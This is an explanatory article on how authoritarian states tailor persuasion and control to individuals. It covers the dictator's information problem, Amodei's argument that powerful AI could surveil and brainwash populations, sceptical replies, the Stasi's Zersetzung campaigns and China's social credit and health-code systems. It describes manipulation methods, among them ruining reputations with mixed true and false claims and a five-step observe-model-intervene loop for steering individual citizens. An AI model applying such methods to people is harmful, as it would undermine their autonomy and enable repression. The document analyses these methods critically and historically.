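# Individually tailored persuasion and control by authoritarian regimes

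## The claim that tailored persuasion gives rulers a new kind of control

Authoritarian governments have always tried to find out what their subjects think and to influence what they do. In individually tailored persuasion and control, they do this by having a computer system estimate a named person's beliefs, likely behaviour and response to different messages or pressures, then choosing a message, reward or threat for that person. A system that makes such estimates is a per-citizen model. Persuasion is tailored when its content depends on information about the recipient. A letter that plays on a parent's worry about a son's university place is tailored, unlike a speech on state radio.

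Secret police have long tailored persuasion by hand to selected targets. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a person's messages and hold a conversation without a human operator, so a state could in principle tailor persuasion to everyone. Researchers and AI executives disagree about whether that would be a new kind of control or only a cheaper version of the old kinds.

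### How autocrats stay in power

*The three pillars of stability* (Gerschewski, 2013) attributes the survival of autocracies to repression, co-optation and legitimation. Repression is the use or threat of physical sanctions to penalize someone and deter particular activities. It ranges from attacks on demonstrators to quieter measures such as surveillance or the refusal of a job. Co-optation means winning loyalty with jobs, money or services instead of punishing disloyalty. Gerschewski applies the word only to people the regime particularly needs, such as generals and business owners, but other scholars extend it to ordinary citizens. Legitimation is the process of gaining support, from active consent to mere toleration. Persuasion is one part of legitimation, because a government also gains support by delivering growth and public order.

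Gerschewski argues that relying on repression alone puts too great a burden on a regime over the long run. He is nearly as doubtful about indoctrination, because regimes that rest on a utopian ideology struggle to keep out outside information for long, and citizens eventually compare the promises with their own lives. The strong claim about AI is, in effect, that it could remove this limit on propaganda.

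### Why frightened subjects are hard to read

When people fear punishment for criticizing the government, they praise it in public and keep their real views to themselves, so the ruler no longer learns what they think. The economist Timur Kuran named this habit preference falsification, and the ruler's resulting ignorance is the dictator's information problem. Wintrobe's classic statement of the problem, in *The Dictator's Dilemma* (1998), is that dictators have enormous power over their people, yet neither force nor money can give them "the minds of their subjects". Dictators cannot rely on their officials for this information either. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that dictators, almost as a rule, end up in an informational vacuum among loyal but incompetent subordinates.

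Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist leader of Romania, discovered the problem on a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989. Party officials had assembled a crowd to support him, the crowd jeered, and within four days he was dead. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, open with this scene and then use a small mathematical model to work out what a ruler's ignorance costs. The ruler is either popular or unpopular. Ruler and opposition both start with the same probability *p* that the ruler is popular, and both then see a public signal, such as the mood of a rally. A popular ruler always gets a show of support. An unpopular one gets it too with probability *q*, and *q* rises with the harshness of the regime, because more people pretend. After a show of support, the probability that the ruler really is popular is

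*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose that *p* is 0.4, and that the opposition will revolt only if it puts its chance of success above 0.3. In a mild regime where *q* is 0.1, a cheering crowd raises the opposition's estimate of the ruler's popularity to 0.87, and the opposition stays at home. In a harsh regime where *q* is 0.8, the same crowd raises the estimate only to 0.45, so the opposition still thinks its chance of success is high enough to revolt. The ruler must either call out the security forces, at a cost and when there may be no revolt to put down, or do nothing and risk a successful revolt. Harshness also makes the security forces less costly to call out, so the most repressive rulers in the model always do so. The rulers who fall are moderately repressive ones who rely on applause instead of the security forces when the opposition does not believe the applause.

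In this setting, the ruler and the opposition know equally little about the ruler's popularity, and better surveillance might change that. A ruler who privately learned the truth would stop mobilising needlessly, and an unpopular one would leave the streets unguarded only as a deliberate bluff. But an honest opinion poll would give the ruler this information without a file on each citizen.

Knowledge of particular people matters for a different decision, whether to arrest opponents or buy off discontent with public services. In the theory Xu (2020) sets out in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, a regime that cannot tell its committed opponents from the mildly discontented relies on public services for everyone, which buy off the mildly discontented and isolate the committed opponents. Once the regime can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. Xu tested this on the Golden Shield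 Project, a digital surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security introduced in stages, by comparing changes in counties that had completed a stage with changes in counties that had not. Counties that piloted the project's street cameras gained about 0.1 political prisoners a year relative to the others, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was 0.13. In counties that had completed an earlier stage, spending on public security rose by an extra 4 to 12 per cent, and spending on welfare grew more slowly than elsewhere.

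This is fairly direct evidence that surveillance changes how a regime governs. Xu also inferred that the police were finding real activists, rather than just widening their definition of an activist, but this is less certain than the counts. The gap in prisoner numbers had closed by 2017, perhaps because the police had already arrested most dissidents or because citizens had learned to hide. Xu had no data to decide between these explanations.

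### Amodei's argument

Xu's theory is about finding and punishing people, which doesn't require changing anyone's opinions. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, makes a much stronger claim in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). His predictions are about what he calls powerful AI, a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running in millions of copies, not about the chatbots of early 2026. He thought such a system might be one or two years away.

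On surveillance, he argues that such an AI could probably break into any computer system, read the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said or done anything to show it. The state could then act against pockets of disloyalty before they grew. On propaganda, he argues that an AI that was part of people's daily lives, and could model and influence them over months or years, could essentially brainwash "many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". Many people already fear the video app TikTok as a channel for Chinese propaganda, and he thinks a personal agent that got to know its user over years and used that knowledge to "shape all of your opinions" would be dramatically more powerful. A ruler with that tool could keep a population loyal under repression that would make most populations rebel.

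Amodei also argues that autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He expects machines to have no such limits. He answers the objection that people might find ways to resist the propaganda by saying that any defence would need AI of comparable power, which a subject population would not have.

Amodei's evidence for the propaganda claim is thin. He points to "AI psychosis", a popular label for delusions that develop around chatbot use, and to people who treat chatbots as girlfriends. An earlier paper, *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), cites an in-house study of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft, in which conversations averaged 23 turns, against nine for text messages between humans. The paper predicts that such companions will become a channel for influence, able to adapt one message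 to each of millions of users at once. This evidence shows that chatbots can strongly affect some people, but not that anyone can control which opinions those people adopt. A ruler would need to instill a particular opinion in most of the population, including people who dislike the ruler and have every reason to distrust the agent. Amodei also hedges, putting a question mark after "most".

### Four abilities inside one claim

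His picture combines four abilities that a regime could have separately. The first is reading belief, which means working out what people think even when they hide it. The second is predicting behaviour, which differs from reading belief because a person can hate the government all their life and never protest, while a neighbour with milder views protests because friends did. The third is changing belief, which is what "brainwashing" refers to. The fourth is steering action, which means getting people to do something or refrain from it whatever they believe.

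A list of silent dissenters requires only the reading of beliefs. Preference falsification is a case of steered action with no change of belief, since the threat works on what people say and their opinions stay where they were. A regime that wanted nothing but quiet streets could ignore opinions altogether and send each likely protester a well-chosen warning, or a job offer, on the right morning. (How much that would achieve depends on how protests grow, since many people join only after others have.)

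Evidence for one ability is therefore poor evidence for another. A chatbot that changes people's answers on a questionnaire in an experiment may still not keep anyone home from a demonstration. Similarly, a camera network can find a fugitive without being able to measure anyone's loyalty.

### The sceptical position

Jennifer Pan and Molly Roberts, who study Chinese censorship and propaganda, gave a more cautious view in an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, published as *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* Pan points out that China had pervasive cameras and preventive repression before large language models existed, so it remains to be seen whether AI makes them more efficient. She also doubts that persuasion in experiments will carry over to ordinary life, where attention is scarce. Roberts describes a game of cat and mouse in which people work out how the government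 is watching them and change what they do. She says research on targeted messages has not found huge effects so far, although a small average effect could conceal a large one on a few very important people.

Roberts concedes that the need to recruit, train and monitor human watchers used to hold governments back, and that a machine lacks an informer's private motives. When Truex asked about propaganda that calms one person down at the moment they might join a protest, Pan conceded that she thought it was coming.

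If citizens adapt, the data used to train the AI also gets worse. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* (Yang) calls this the authoritarian data problem. Using an AI experiment and Chinese censorship data, Yang found that automated censorship became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, and that more data did not easily fix it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which self-censorship and coded language leave less sensitive material for training. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that officials also make the data worse, because they have reasons to distort the numbers they report. Any system that flags dissenters must also trade off false alarms against missed threats.

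Yang's finding makes Amodei's list of silent dissenters less plausible but does not rule it out. A censorship system classifies posts, so a frightened public can deprive it of data by not posting. A model of each citizen could draw on purchases, movements, friendships and years of private talk with an assistant. Burtell and Woodside cite research in which users of Replika, another companion chatbot, fairly soon became comfortable sharing intimate details of their lives. The disagreement is therefore about whether the people a regime most wants to find still leave traces once they know that someone is looking. People would presumably tell an assistant much less if everyone knew it reported to the regime.

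### What would count as new in kind

A capability is new in kind if it lets a state do something it could not do with as many police, informers and traditional broadcasts as it could afford. The limit on what a state can afford matters because, with unlimited staff, it could give every citizen a personal minder, and then almost nothing that AI does would be new.

In a country of 50 million adults, a state that wanted minders to talk with every adult for one hour a week would need 1.25 million of them, each spending 40 hours a week in conversation. For an hour a day it would need 8.75 million, more than one adult in six, and the minders would need supervision too. A determined regime might pay for the smaller force but could hardly pay for the larger one. Lower cost gives rulers a new kind of control if software can do the larger force's work at a price the state can afford, but not if the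 software only sorts existing police files faster.

The software also has to work well. A loyalty score for every citizen is no use to a ruler if the scores are wrong. Tailoring is useful only if it has a personalisation effect, which is the extra change in attitude or behaviour that a tailored message produces over an equally good untailored one. If that effect is close to zero, a regime could write one good message and broadcast it to everybody, as propaganda ministries have long done.

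Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI can confirm the identity of someone whose picture is already on file but is far less reliable at picking risky strangers out of millions, a difference they call "not of degree but of kind". Their distinction is between tasks that are easy and hard for the machine, whereas the affordability test compares the machine with the staff it would replace, so the two can classify the same task differently. Recognising a known face at every railway station in a country is easy for AI, for example, yet no affordable number of police officers could memorise all the faces. Tools that fail the affordability test may also make a regime harder to remove, simply because it can now buy more of them.

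### The loop from observation to intervention

François Chollet, in *What worries me about AI*, an essay from 2018, when he was a researcher at Google, described the mechanism that would make tailored control powerful. Social network companies could measure their users and also decide what information those users saw. Anyone who has both can keep adjusting the information and watching the result until people behave as intended. In the hands of a state, and with one citizen as the target, the loop has five links:

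1. Observe. The state collects the person's messages, movements, purchases or conversations with an assistant.
2. Model. A system estimates what the person believes, what they may do, and how they would respond to different approaches.
3. Choose an intervention. This might be an argument, a favour, a warning, a visit from the police, or nothing at all.
4. Measure. The state checks what the person said or did afterwards.
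5. Update. The system revises its estimate of this person, and of similar people, before the next attempt.

Ordinary surveillance covers the start of the loop. Mass propaganda consists almost entirely of intervention, and the broadcaster rarely learns how any one listener responded. Real systems, from the East German secret police to present-day chatbots, have had only some of the steps, so each case should be judged by which steps worked and on whom.

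Measurement may be the hardest part to build, because the dictator's information problem returns there. A system can easily record whether people comply, but not what they believe. If it corrects itself against compliance, it will get better at producing compliance, and a citizen who has learned to say the right things to the assistant will count as a success. That may satisfy a ruler who wants to prevent unrest in the short term, but it would not tell the ruler whether people had changed their minds or had only become more careful.

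## East Germany: tailored control carried out by people

The German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in East Germany from 1949 to 1990, tried to use people to carry out every step from observation to intervention. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, watched much of the population. It also ran secret campaigns against far fewer opponents, tailoring each campaign to the weaknesses of one person or group. Most of its records survived, which allows at least a rough estimate of how much labour this took.

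### Staff, informers and files

Shortly before it collapsed, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the federal agency that kept its files after German reunification. The informers were ordinary citizens who stayed in their jobs and secretly reported on colleagues, neighbours and friends. The informer figure is a historian's reconstruction, and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives an earlier estimate of 174,000. Staff and informers together made up about 1.7 per cent of the GDR's 16.4 million inhabitants. The Stasi had one full-time employee for every 180 citizens, while the KGB had one for every 595 Soviet citizens (Jedlitschka, *The Lives of Others*, 2012).

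This was probably close to the most that a state of that size could sustain, but it fell far short of a personal minder for everyone. Even an hour's conversation a week with every adult would have required several times the Stasi's full-time staff.

According to the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Fact-Sheet*, the files fill 111 kilometres of shelving and contain about 887 million sheets. A central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. The Stasi had nothing like an individual model of most of these people. Jedlitschka describes personal files ranging from a few pages, often left over from a routine security check, to more than a hundred volumes documenting large parts of a life.

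The Stasi also tried to find out what the public thought. In October 1989 it had 2,192 officers working on postal control, with machines for opening and resealing envelopes. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online document collection, they used the letters partly to write reports on the mood of different social groups. Private letters could reveal opinions that people hid in public, as long as the writers did not suspect that someone was reading them.

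### How Zersetzung worked

In its first decades the Stasi mostly arrested the people it took for enemies. According to LAkD's *Zersetzung* (2025), a short history from the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship, the Stasi changed its method because political arrests had become diplomatically embarrassing. In the 1970s the GDR joined the United Nations and signed the Helsinki Final Act, which committed it to human rights, and Western embassies and press offices opened in East Berlin.

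The alternative was Zersetzung, usually translated as "decomposition". Officers secretly damaged a person's career, friendships and confidence until the person had no strength left to oppose the regime. They tried to make the damage look like bad luck or the malice of acquaintances. Directive 1/76, issued in January 1976, set out the procedure.

An officer opened an operational case, usually after a hint that someone had broken one of the GDR's political laws. The Stasi then investigated the suspect and made enquiries among family, friends and colleagues. Officers looked for weak points such as a drinking problem, a failing marriage or concealed homosexuality, and the Stasi taught them not to use the same scheme on everybody. They wrote a plan of measures, which the head of the department or district office had to approve. Plans against a group or a prominent individual needed approval from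 the minister or the responsible deputy.

The directive suggested breaking a target's self-confidence by arranging a series of failures at work and in social life. Officers were to ruin reputations by mixing true, checkable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to disprove. The Stasi taught "operational psychology" at its own law college, and the Stasi-Mediathek holds a captain's thesis on using Zersetzung against people in the arts.

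The Stasi could also target someone by not arresting them. In November 1976 it arrested several members of a dissident circle in Jena but deliberately left another member, Siegfried Reiprich, free. Interrogators told the prisoners or hinted to them that Reiprich had testified against them. After the GDR deported the prisoners to the West, some of them discussed the suspicion in public, and it did not disappear completely until the files were opened.

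Zersetzung had all five links of the loop. The Stasi's 1985 dictionary required officers to define a concrete goal for each operation and document the results. It also mentions gradually changing hostile beliefs, but Reiprich's friends did not become communists, and nobody seems to have expected them to. In practice, Zersetzung was tailored control over what people could do and involved very little persuasion.

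The number of people subjected to Zersetzung is hard to establish. In 2007 Saxony's commissioner for the Stasi files estimated that about 5,000 people had suffered lasting harm, or roughly one East German in 3,300. The historian Mike Dennis puts the number of operational cases at 4,500 to 5,000 a year in the late 1980s, though not every case led to Zersetzung.

### The Pankow peace circle

In 1983 the Stasi set out to break up a peace group in Pankow, a district of East Berlin. The group met in the local church and could work only with the parish's consent. The pastor was an active member, so the Stasi tried to damage her reputation in the parish.

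The Stasi began by circulating photomontages in the parish and the group that showed the pastor's partner as a cuckolded husband. The rumour of an affair unsettled the parish, and after four weeks the pastor reported the pictures to the police. The Stasi then had the police summon her friends, relatives and even strangers for questioning, and each interview spread the story further. When she tried to withdraw the complaint, the police refused, and they dropped the investigation months later without a result. Meanwhile the Stasi sent large numbers of its own people to the group's public events to steer and stifle the discussion. According to LAkD, the Stasi wanted less to win the argument than to make the evenings unattractive to anyone looking for open, critical conversation.

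A rough estimate of the effort, assuming that the operation lasted half a year, looks like this:

- Four case officers working full time: 4,160 hours.
- Five informers in the parish, each giving three hours a week: 390 hours.
- Twenty staff attending six public events for four hours each: 480 hours.
- Thirty police interviews at six hours each, counting two officers and the paperwork: 180 hours.
- Photomontages, observation and typing: 200 hours.

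The total is about 5,400 hours, or three years of work for one person. The figure of four officers is consistent with accounts of how the Stasi staffed operations against groups, but the other inputs are guesses. If the officers spent only half their time on the case, the total falls to just under two years.

At an estimated three years of staff time per operation, the Stasi's entire full-time staff could have run about 30,000 operations a year, or one for every 540 inhabitants. That would have left nobody to check passports, open letters or spy on West Germany. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the Stasi could not have treated the whole population this way.

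### What dense spying did to the population

Far more people lived among informers than were ever targets of Zersetzung. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) has the best evidence on how this affected them. Such effects are hard to measure because the Stasi did not place informers at random. In a simple comparison of all counties, people in counties with more informers were slightly more trusting, but this could just be because the Stasi sent informers to places where people already trusted and organised with one another.

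Lichter and colleagues got round this by comparing people within pairs of neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. Berlin decided almost everything centrally, but each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy, so the two counties had the same laws and often a similar history but different numbers of informers. The researchers also predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, to remove the effect of local reasons for recruiting more informers. Their data on people come from a household survey that began in the GDR in June 1990, and they assigned each person to the county where they lived before the Berlin Wall fell.

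Informers who actively spied made up 0.38 per cent of the average county's population, and the share ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent across counties. One standard deviation, a measure of how widely counties normally vary, was about 14 informers per 10,000 inhabitants. An increase of that size lowered trust in strangers by 0.10 standard deviations and political interest by 0.26. It also cut the share of people intending to vote by 4.5 percentage points, reduced monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

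The effects on political interest were there immediately after reunification, before citizens could read their files, so the later revelations about the Stasi cannot have caused them. The income gap appeared only in the mid-1990s. Informer density also did not predict differences between the paired counties in the 1920s and 1930s, as it would have done if the more heavily spied-on places had always been different. (These figures are from the working paper. Lichter and colleagues published the journal article in 2021.)

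The effect on trust is less certain than the other findings. *Big Brother Watches You (Even When He's Dead)* (D'Acunto, Schnorpfeil and Weber, 2022) also used informer densities along district borders and the same household survey, but found no relation between surveillance and trust, education or wealth. The two results may be compatible, because this study looked only at heads of households and its statistical design differs somewhat. But the methods are similar enough that the missing effect is a reason for some caution about the trust finding.

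D'Acunto and colleagues did find lasting conformity. Decades later, people from counties that had been heavily spied on were more likely to report mainstream political views and less likely to take out loans, which German social norms discourage. They also went to church less, although they were no less likely to hold religious beliefs. The GDR had disapproved of churchgoing, so surveillance seems to have changed what people did in public but not what they believed. This is the pattern one would expect from preference falsification, and it apparently outlasted the surveillance.

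### Why the regime still fell

In the autumn of 1989 hundreds of thousands of East Germans demonstrated against the government. Erich Honecker, the party leader, lost power in October, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. On 4 December citizens occupied the Stasi's office in Erfurt, and by mid-January they were inside its headquarters in Berlin. Jedlitschka notes that the speed of these events stunned everyone, including Stasi employees.

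In a report of 1 June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, about 60 of whom it considered the hard core. It had sent the party leadership secret reports since the 1950s, and Germany's federal archive has published several years of them (Bundesarchiv, 2025). But a list of 2,500 activists was of little use for understanding a crowd of hundreds of thousands, most of whom had never belonged to an opposition group. Kuran explains 1989 as a cascade in which people who had hidden their discontent joined the protests once enough others had done so.

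The leaders also made poor use of what they were told. Shortages, the ban on travel to the West and the rigged local elections of May 1989 were well-known causes of discontent. Honecker's circle blamed hostile forces and refused reform, while tens of thousands of citizens left through Hungary after it opened its border in September. Egorov and Sonin's informational vacuum therefore explains only part of what happened, since the GDR's rulers had a great deal of information and would not act on it.

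The East German regime had also lost Soviet backing. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising across the GDR in June 1953, but in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev's government was unwilling to use force to save its allies, and the Soviet troops stationed in the country stayed in their barracks. When about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the East German security forces were ready in large numbers but let them pass. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, the opposition's chance of success determines whether it revolts. The loss of Soviet backing raised that chance, regardless of how much the Stasi knew about anyone.

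The regime's fall in 1989 is useful but imperfect evidence of how well tailored control works. Detailed knowledge of the activists was not enough to save the regime, but the organised opposition had stayed small for more than a decade, and Zersetzung may be one reason. The GDR also depended unusually heavily on a foreign army, so its fall is a weaker guide to a regime with a large and loyal army of its own.

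### Which limits were matters of labour cost

Paperwork was a large part of what limited the Stasi. People had to read the letters, compare the informers' reports, work out a target's weaknesses and draft the plan. Language models can do much of this, and the Bundesarchiv already uses AI to help read the Stasi's index cards. Automated surveillance has also taken over part of the work of watching people, most visibly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang.

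On the Pankow estimate, if software took over nine tenths of the case officers' work, the operation would need about 1,670 hours instead of 5,400, and the same staff could run roughly three times as many operations. That is a large gain but nowhere near enough to reach everyone, because people would still have to attend the meetings and conduct the interviews. The gain is much larger if the target's social life is online, where software can also spread rumours and derail discussions. An informer's access to confidences is harder to replace because it came from being a friend or colleague, although a software assistant that people confide in might eventually provide something similar.

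The Stasi was also limited by the need for secrecy, and cheap labour could make secrecy harder to keep. For weeks, the dissident Wolfgang Templin was visited by angry strangers who had received cards in his name answering their small ads. He collected the cards and showed them to later visitors, who saw that something was wrong and calmed down. When live chicks were about to arrive by freight and the police came to ask about his business dealings, he made the affair public. The West German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported it, and the Stasi stopped. A few thousand victims scattered across a country may each blame bad luck or a disloyal friend, but millions would talk to each other about what had happened to them. Personalised favours and friendly arguments can keep working after people discover them more easily than sabotage can, so a regime that wanted to reach everybody would have reason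 to prefer them.

Saving labour would not have made Honecker accept unwelcome reports or restored the Soviet guarantee. A system that identified every marcher in Leipzig could have helped the police make arrests the next day, but the government would still have had to decide that evening whether to use force, and to judge whether its own men would obey.

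## China's social credit system and health codes

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, company records and local experiments, and most of it deals with unpaid debts and broken regulations. Many people outside China believe that it uses cameras and internet monitoring to give each citizen a national score, which falls when they criticise the government and determines whether they can travel, borrow or get a good job, but no such score exists. The health codes that China introduced during the covid-19 pandemic gave officials more direct control over individuals, and in June 2022 officials in the city of Zhengzhou used them against a protest.

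### What the system consists of

The best-known penalties come from the courts. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court opened an online blacklist of people who refuse to obey court rulings, typically debtors who have not paid what a judge ordered. It publishes their names and partly obscured identity numbers. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court has also arranged with banks and transport authorities to stop people on the list from buying luxury goods and tickets for planes and high-speed trains. By July 2019 the courts had listed more than 14.5 million people and blocked about 27.3 million purchases of plane tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). The blacklist punishes millions of named individuals, but the authorities only need to know whether each person has obeyed the court.

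Each regulator keeps a blacklist for its own industry. In *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), Yale legal scholar Jeremy Daum describes how agencies have agreed to penalise one another's worst offenders. A firm that the food regulator blacklists for selling tainted food may therefore have trouble getting permission to trade securities. Almost no blacklist other than the courts' leads to a travel ban.

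Companies also have compliance records. In the 2022 article *China's social credit score*, Brussee, then an analyst at the China research institute MERICS, wrote that the market regulator planned to grade companies from A to D and inspect those with poor grades more closely. Even these ratings can be uninformative. The technology company Alibaba had the highest possible score in Zhejiang province despite its monopolistic behaviour and the government's crackdown on technology firms.

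Local points schemes for residents come closest to the popular picture of social credit. Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province, began scoring its residents in 2014 and deducted points for things like littering and jaywalking. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied the 2019 rules of a city of one million people that they call Meritown, whose scheme covered a wider range of behaviour than any other in China. According to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of their study by SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, every adult started with 1,000 points and could lose points under 265 rules and gain them under 124. People with the top grade, AAA, got perks such as discounted heating bills, while the police monitored those with the bottom grade, D.

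Much of the information came from existing traffic police and bank records, while neighbourhood committee staff reported everyday conduct such as how people disposed of their rubbish. About two thirds of the punishable acts already broke some law or regulation, but the politically important rules covered acts that did not. Seventy-one severe offences lowered a person's grade at once. Political behaviour was the largest category, making up a quarter of them. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal but unwelcome to officials.

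Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities had this type of scheme. Higher counts, such as the at least 62 local pilots that Fu and Hou mention, include places that only publish lists of trustworthy and untrustworthy people.

### The national score that never came

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build the social credit system by 2020. Daum points out that neither this plan nor any other high-level legal document on the system mentions a social credit score. Brussee found a near-exception in a State Council document from late 2016, which proposed to "explore" a scoring system for personal integrity. Cities were already experimenting by then. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions and online comments, and Suzhou planned to penalise people who missed reservations or cheated in online games.

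The experiments became controversial inside China. Official media complained that the scores restricted citizens' legal rights and tracked behaviour unrelated to credit. By 2019 the central authorities had ruled that cities could not use scores to penalise anyone. Wenzhou introduced a scheme that only gave encouragement, and in 2021 Rongcheng made its own scheme voluntary and limited it to rewards. Brussee says few people use the surviving schemes, which he compares to airline loyalty programmes. Rogier Creemers of Leiden University, who has analysed the system's legal framework, called Brussee's book *Social Credit* (2023) "a useful corrective to dominant narratives".

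The government published a draft social credit law for comment in November 2022 but had not enacted it by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council jointly issued guidelines with 23 measures for a system covering all types of entities under unified rules. The guidelines still contained no universal score and concentrated on whether businesses could trust one another, as Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) noted. Interesse's *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* describes the penalties for companies that officials class as seriously dishonest, which include losing access to government funds and tax incentives.

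The State Council next announced a national framework for evaluating companies' credit, partly to help small firms borrow, as Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026) reported in April. The system is therefore becoming more unified, but mainly as a way to regulate business.

### The European ban on social scoring

The idea of a Chinese national score came up in European parliamentary debates, and the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, including inferred or predicted ones. Such a rating is illegal if it leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The European Commission's original proposal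 covered only public authorities, but the final law also covers private companies. Lenders can still use financial records to judge whether someone will repay a loan.

Meritown's scheme might fall outside the ban, even though someone who lost points for not wearing a mask could in principle lose a heating discount. The Act applies only to AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that merely carries out rules written entirely by people, which might include a simple table of points or a court blacklist. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, the purpose an authoritarian government would most likely give for a per-citizen model. The ban covers harmful ratings, so it would not by itself stop a government from sending each citizen a tailored message, although another part of the Act bans some kinds of harmful manipulation.

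### What Chinese citizens think of it

The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users between February and April 2018. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. The sample matched China's internet users in age, gender and region, but it was self-selected. Freie Universität Berlin's *Study* (2018) reports that the survey went out to more than 350,000 people, who could choose whether to take part. Kostka acknowledged that people may have answered cautiously, although approval was also high in 15 longer interviews.

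A bigger difficulty is that respondents may have been approving of commercial schemes rather than government ones. More than 80 per cent of them used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit, an app from an Alibaba affiliate that let people with high scores hire bicycles without a deposit. Only 43 per cent lived in a place with a government pilot, and just 11 per cent of those people knew they were part of one. The survey is good evidence that people liked the commercial apps, but much weaker evidence that they supported scoring by the state.

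*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) reports an experiment on how learning about the social credit system affects support for it. The experiment randomly assigned 750 students at three universities to four groups. One group read about the system keeping social order, for instance by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use for political repression, such as punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and a control group read about neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10, and learning about repression lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. Reading about social order did not raise support.

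At least ten local governments had in fact written penalties for petitioners or protesters into their schemes, but the students had had little chance to hear about this. Of 646 reports on social credit from the main state media, only 2.8 per cent were at all negative, and only one mentioned political repression, in a single sentence. The effect was also larger among students who relied on state media alone.

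Support fell further in another survey of young people, *What do young Chinese think about social credit?* by Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020). Chinese respondents' approval of a single score based on many kinds of behaviour dropped from 53 to 29 per cent after they were told about its possible good and bad effects. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so it is weaker evidence than the experiment, but it measured support for the national score that foreigners imagine.

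*Knowing Is Disturbing*, by Guo and Kostka, reports the most relevant result for tailored control, from a mid-2023 experiment with 4,507 people. Participants read about a fictional person, Xiao Zhang, and imagined being in the same situation. In the public version, cameras in public places recorded Xiao Zhang along with everyone else. In the personal version, the authorities recorded Xiao Zhang's own payments, journeys and chats. Both versions lowered approval only slightly on an index that added up four five-point ratings, but the personal version's effect was roughly twice as large (about 0.53 points, compared with about 0.25).

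Participants were also 4.9 per cent more positive about real government practices than about fictional ones. Guo and Kostka suggest that this may reflect preference falsification, though people may also have justified to themselves a system they live under. If people do become less supportive when they know the state is watching them personally, a regime that models each citizen has a reason to keep the model secret.

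### Whether people behaved differently

In Kostka's survey, 17 per cent said they had dropped online contacts because of social credit, and almost one in five said they had changed what they posted to protect their score. Kostka writes in FES's *Closing Regulatory Loopholes or Imposing Total Control?* that more people said they had changed their behaviour to earn a better rating than out of fear of punishment. Nearly everyone who knew they were in a government pilot reported some change, such as volunteering or donating more. But people who knew this made up only 7 per cent of the sample, or about 155 people, and their answers were self-reported, with no comparison group.

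The court blacklist has the more concrete aim of making debtors pay. By May 2018 the courts had listed 10.59 million individuals and companies, and 2.46 million individuals had complied, according to China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018). Some of them would presumably have paid anyway, so the headline probably overstates the blacklist's effect. The number of people on the list fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade and fell again in 2025. A Supreme People's Court official called this a "positive signal", but changes in how courts enforce their rulings could also have shortened the list.

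People can evade even a simple ban. Cao describes a debtor named Gu, from Jiangsu province, who illegally bought plane and high-speed rail tickets and went abroad 25 times. With his own bank account frozen, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. The state had his identity number and a legal order against him, but it took a criminal investigation to find out how he was spending his money. A court eventually convicted him.

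### The red codes in Zhengzhou

From April 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan province had trouble withdrawing their savings. Many decided to go to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and demand their money from the authorities.

At that time, anyone moving around a Chinese city needed a health code, a green, yellow or red status on a phone app. People scanned a QR code at the entrance to a station or shop, and the app displayed their colour. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai news site, explained that red was only for people who had covid or had been in close contact with someone who did. A red code shut them out of public places. According to the political scientist Patricia Thornton, depositors who reached Zhengzhou by train had green codes that turned red when they scanned the QR code at the station's south exit, so they could not leave.

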